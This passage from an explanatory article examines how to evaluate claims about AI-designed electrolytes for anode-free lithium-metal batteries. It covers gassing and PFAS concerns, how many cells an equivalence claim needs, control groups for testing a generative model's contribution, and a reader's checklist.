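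Gas is easy to miss in a steel coin cell, but it inflates a pouch cell and pushes the layers apart. Kim and Cha warn that too much fluorinated solvent can cause severe gassing and raise viscosity and cost. Flammability also needs a test on the whole cell. Menkin and colleagues describe an encouraging result in which fully charged anode-free cells with the concentrated dual-salt electrolyte passed a nail penetration test after 50 cycles. Cycling can leave finely divided lithium, so a test on fresh cells would have been less convincing.

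Many of the best electrolytes depend on fluorinated liquids that are expensive and persist in the environment. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *Weakly‐Coordinating Non‐Fluorinated Diluents for Local High‐Concentration Electrolytes in Advanced Lithium Metal Batteries* that many fluorinated diluents count as PFAS, the "forever chemicals" that regulators are trying to restrict, or persist like them. Some can also speed up the breakdown of lithium metal and dry out the cell. Cui and colleagues caution that fluorine-free alternatives such as anisole aren't automatically harmless or inert.

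Kim, Oyakhire and colleagues used machine learning to design electrolytes with fluorine-free solvents and reached a CE of 99.70%, higher than several fluorinated ethers reached in the same kind of test. The review *Uncovering battery electrochemical mechanisms by artificial intelligence* says the result still needs external validation. An electrolyte that matched F5DEE's efficiency without fluorinated solvents would be an advance, but comparing CE alone would not show it.

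### How many cells a claim of equality needs

Work by Jeff Dahn's group at Dalhousie University illustrates how hard it is to improve on a strong benchmark. In *Cycling Performance of NMC811 Anode-Free Pouch Cells with 65 Different Electrolyte Formulations*, Eldesoky, Louli and colleagues (2021) added various additives and solvents to the group's dual-salt electrolyte. They tested all 65 mixtures the same way, in anode-free pouch cells at 40 °C with a 3.47 mAh/cm² cathode, and compared the total energy each delivered over 140 cycles. Total energy doesn't depend on which cycle is counted as 100%.

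Only five mixtures did better than the base electrolyte, and only slightly, though Menkin and colleagues count four. One of those four contained lithium perchlorate, and they note that perchlorates pose a fire and explosion hazard. Even the best mixtures would probably fall well short of what electric vehicles need, which the Dalhousie team puts at 80% of capacity remaining after 800 cycles. In an anode-free cell without a lithium reserve, that requires a CE of about 99.97%.

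Menkin and colleagues' chart shows the average and range of paired cells where a pair was available, so some mixtures' results may come from a single cell. With so many mixtures, chance alone will produce some apparent winners. Suppose all 65 were equally good, the team tested each in two cells, and identical cells varied with a standard deviation of 2%. The top-scoring mixture would then typically look about 3% better than it was. With a standard deviation of 5%, close to the lower figure that Ma and colleagues gave for their hand-built cells, it would look about 8% better. Retesting the winners in new cells and judging them only on the new results would correct for this.

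A claim that two electrolytes are equal needs more cells than most battery papers report. A test that finds no significant difference isn't enough, because a small, noisy experiment will usually find none. The researcher has to choose the largest difference that would be unimportant, δ, and show that the true difference is smaller. If identical cells have a standard deviation σ, the number needed for each electrolyte is roughly

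n ≈ 17 × (σ/δ)²

This gives an 80% chance of showing that two electrolytes are equal when they are, with the usual 5% risk of wrongly claiming that they are. If cells vary by 5% and the researcher wants to rule out a 5% difference, the test needs about 17 cells of each electrolyte. Halving the variation, or accepting a 10% difference, reduces this to about five, or slightly more because small samples give an uncertain estimate of the variation. Some of the cells should come from separate batches made on different days, since cells from one batch can share a mistake.

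Testing three cells of each electrolyte can miss a large difference in CE. The Chicago laboratory's CE measurements for the ether EMP had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. With that variation, the measured difference between two electrolytes tested in three cells each has a 95% margin of error of about 0.34 points. Two electrolytes that both measured 99.5% could really have CEs of 99.35% and 99.65%. The first would last 34 cycles in an anode-free cell and the second 63, according to the compounding formula.

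### Isolating the model's contribution

Even if a new electrolyte clearly matches the best one, that doesn't prove the model was useful. The model may have closely copied a good recipe from its training data, or chemists may have picked the one promising candidate out of hundreds. To find out, researchers could run the same number of laboratory tests on each of three groups: candidates the model generates, random picks from its training data, and recipes that experienced chemists choose for the same targets.

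Random picks show how often known electrolytes meet the targets without any design. They are a demanding control when the model's database is carefully curated, because many of the examples in it may already be good. Some picks should also be the training examples whose recorded properties are closest to the targets, since looking up a good recipe takes much less work than training a transformer. The chemists' group shows whether the model adds anything to ordinary expertise. In the Dalhousie study, the chemists' own ideas beat a strong baseline about once in 13 tries.

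A simple formula would make a useful fourth group. Kim, Oyakhire and colleagues fitted one to their data:

−log₁₀(1 − CE) = 2.112 − 4.481 × sO + 0.052 × FO + 0.188 × InOr − 13.460 × aC

Here sO is roughly the fraction of all atoms that are oxygen in the solvent, and aC the fraction that are carbon in the negative ions. FO is the ratio of fluorine to oxygen, and InOr the ratio of inorganic to organic elements. If nothing else changes, lowering sO by 0.05 cuts the predicted lithium loss by about 40%. On data held back from training, the formula did about as well as three more complicated models. A chemist can evaluate it in a spreadsheet, so a generator's complexity isn't yet justified if it can't beat the formula on CE.

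All the groups need the same rules on price, delivery time and synthesis. If experts remove unstable candidates from the model's list, they should screen the other lists too, without knowing which list is the model's. The testers shouldn't know where each candidate came from either, and the team should set the threshold for success before anyone builds the first cell. A candidate that won't dissolve or that nobody can make counts as a failure, since otherwise the group with the most impractical ideas would get extra chances.

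Twenty candidates per group would usually be enough to distinguish a 50% success rate from 10%, but distinguishing 50% from 25% would take nearly 60 per group. Synthesizing that many new molecules would be a lot of work, but testing that many mixtures of known ingredients is feasible. With these mixtures, a laboratory could also test how well the model chooses amounts, separately from how well it invents solvents.

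### A checklist for claims of AI-designed electrolytes

- Find out what the model generated: a new molecule, a new combination of known ones, or only new amounts.
- Look for the number of candidates the researchers generated, made and tested, including the failures.
- Check that they tested a named, strong benchmark in the same cells.
- For CE, look for the method, current, capacity per area, cycles averaged and first-cycle loss.
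- For a full cell, look for the cathode, its charge per area, the amount of electrolyte, the temperature, the pressure and any spare lithium.
- If the claim is "as good as", check the number of cells and the size of difference they could have detected.
- If the claim is that AI made the difference, look for a control group with the same number of tests.
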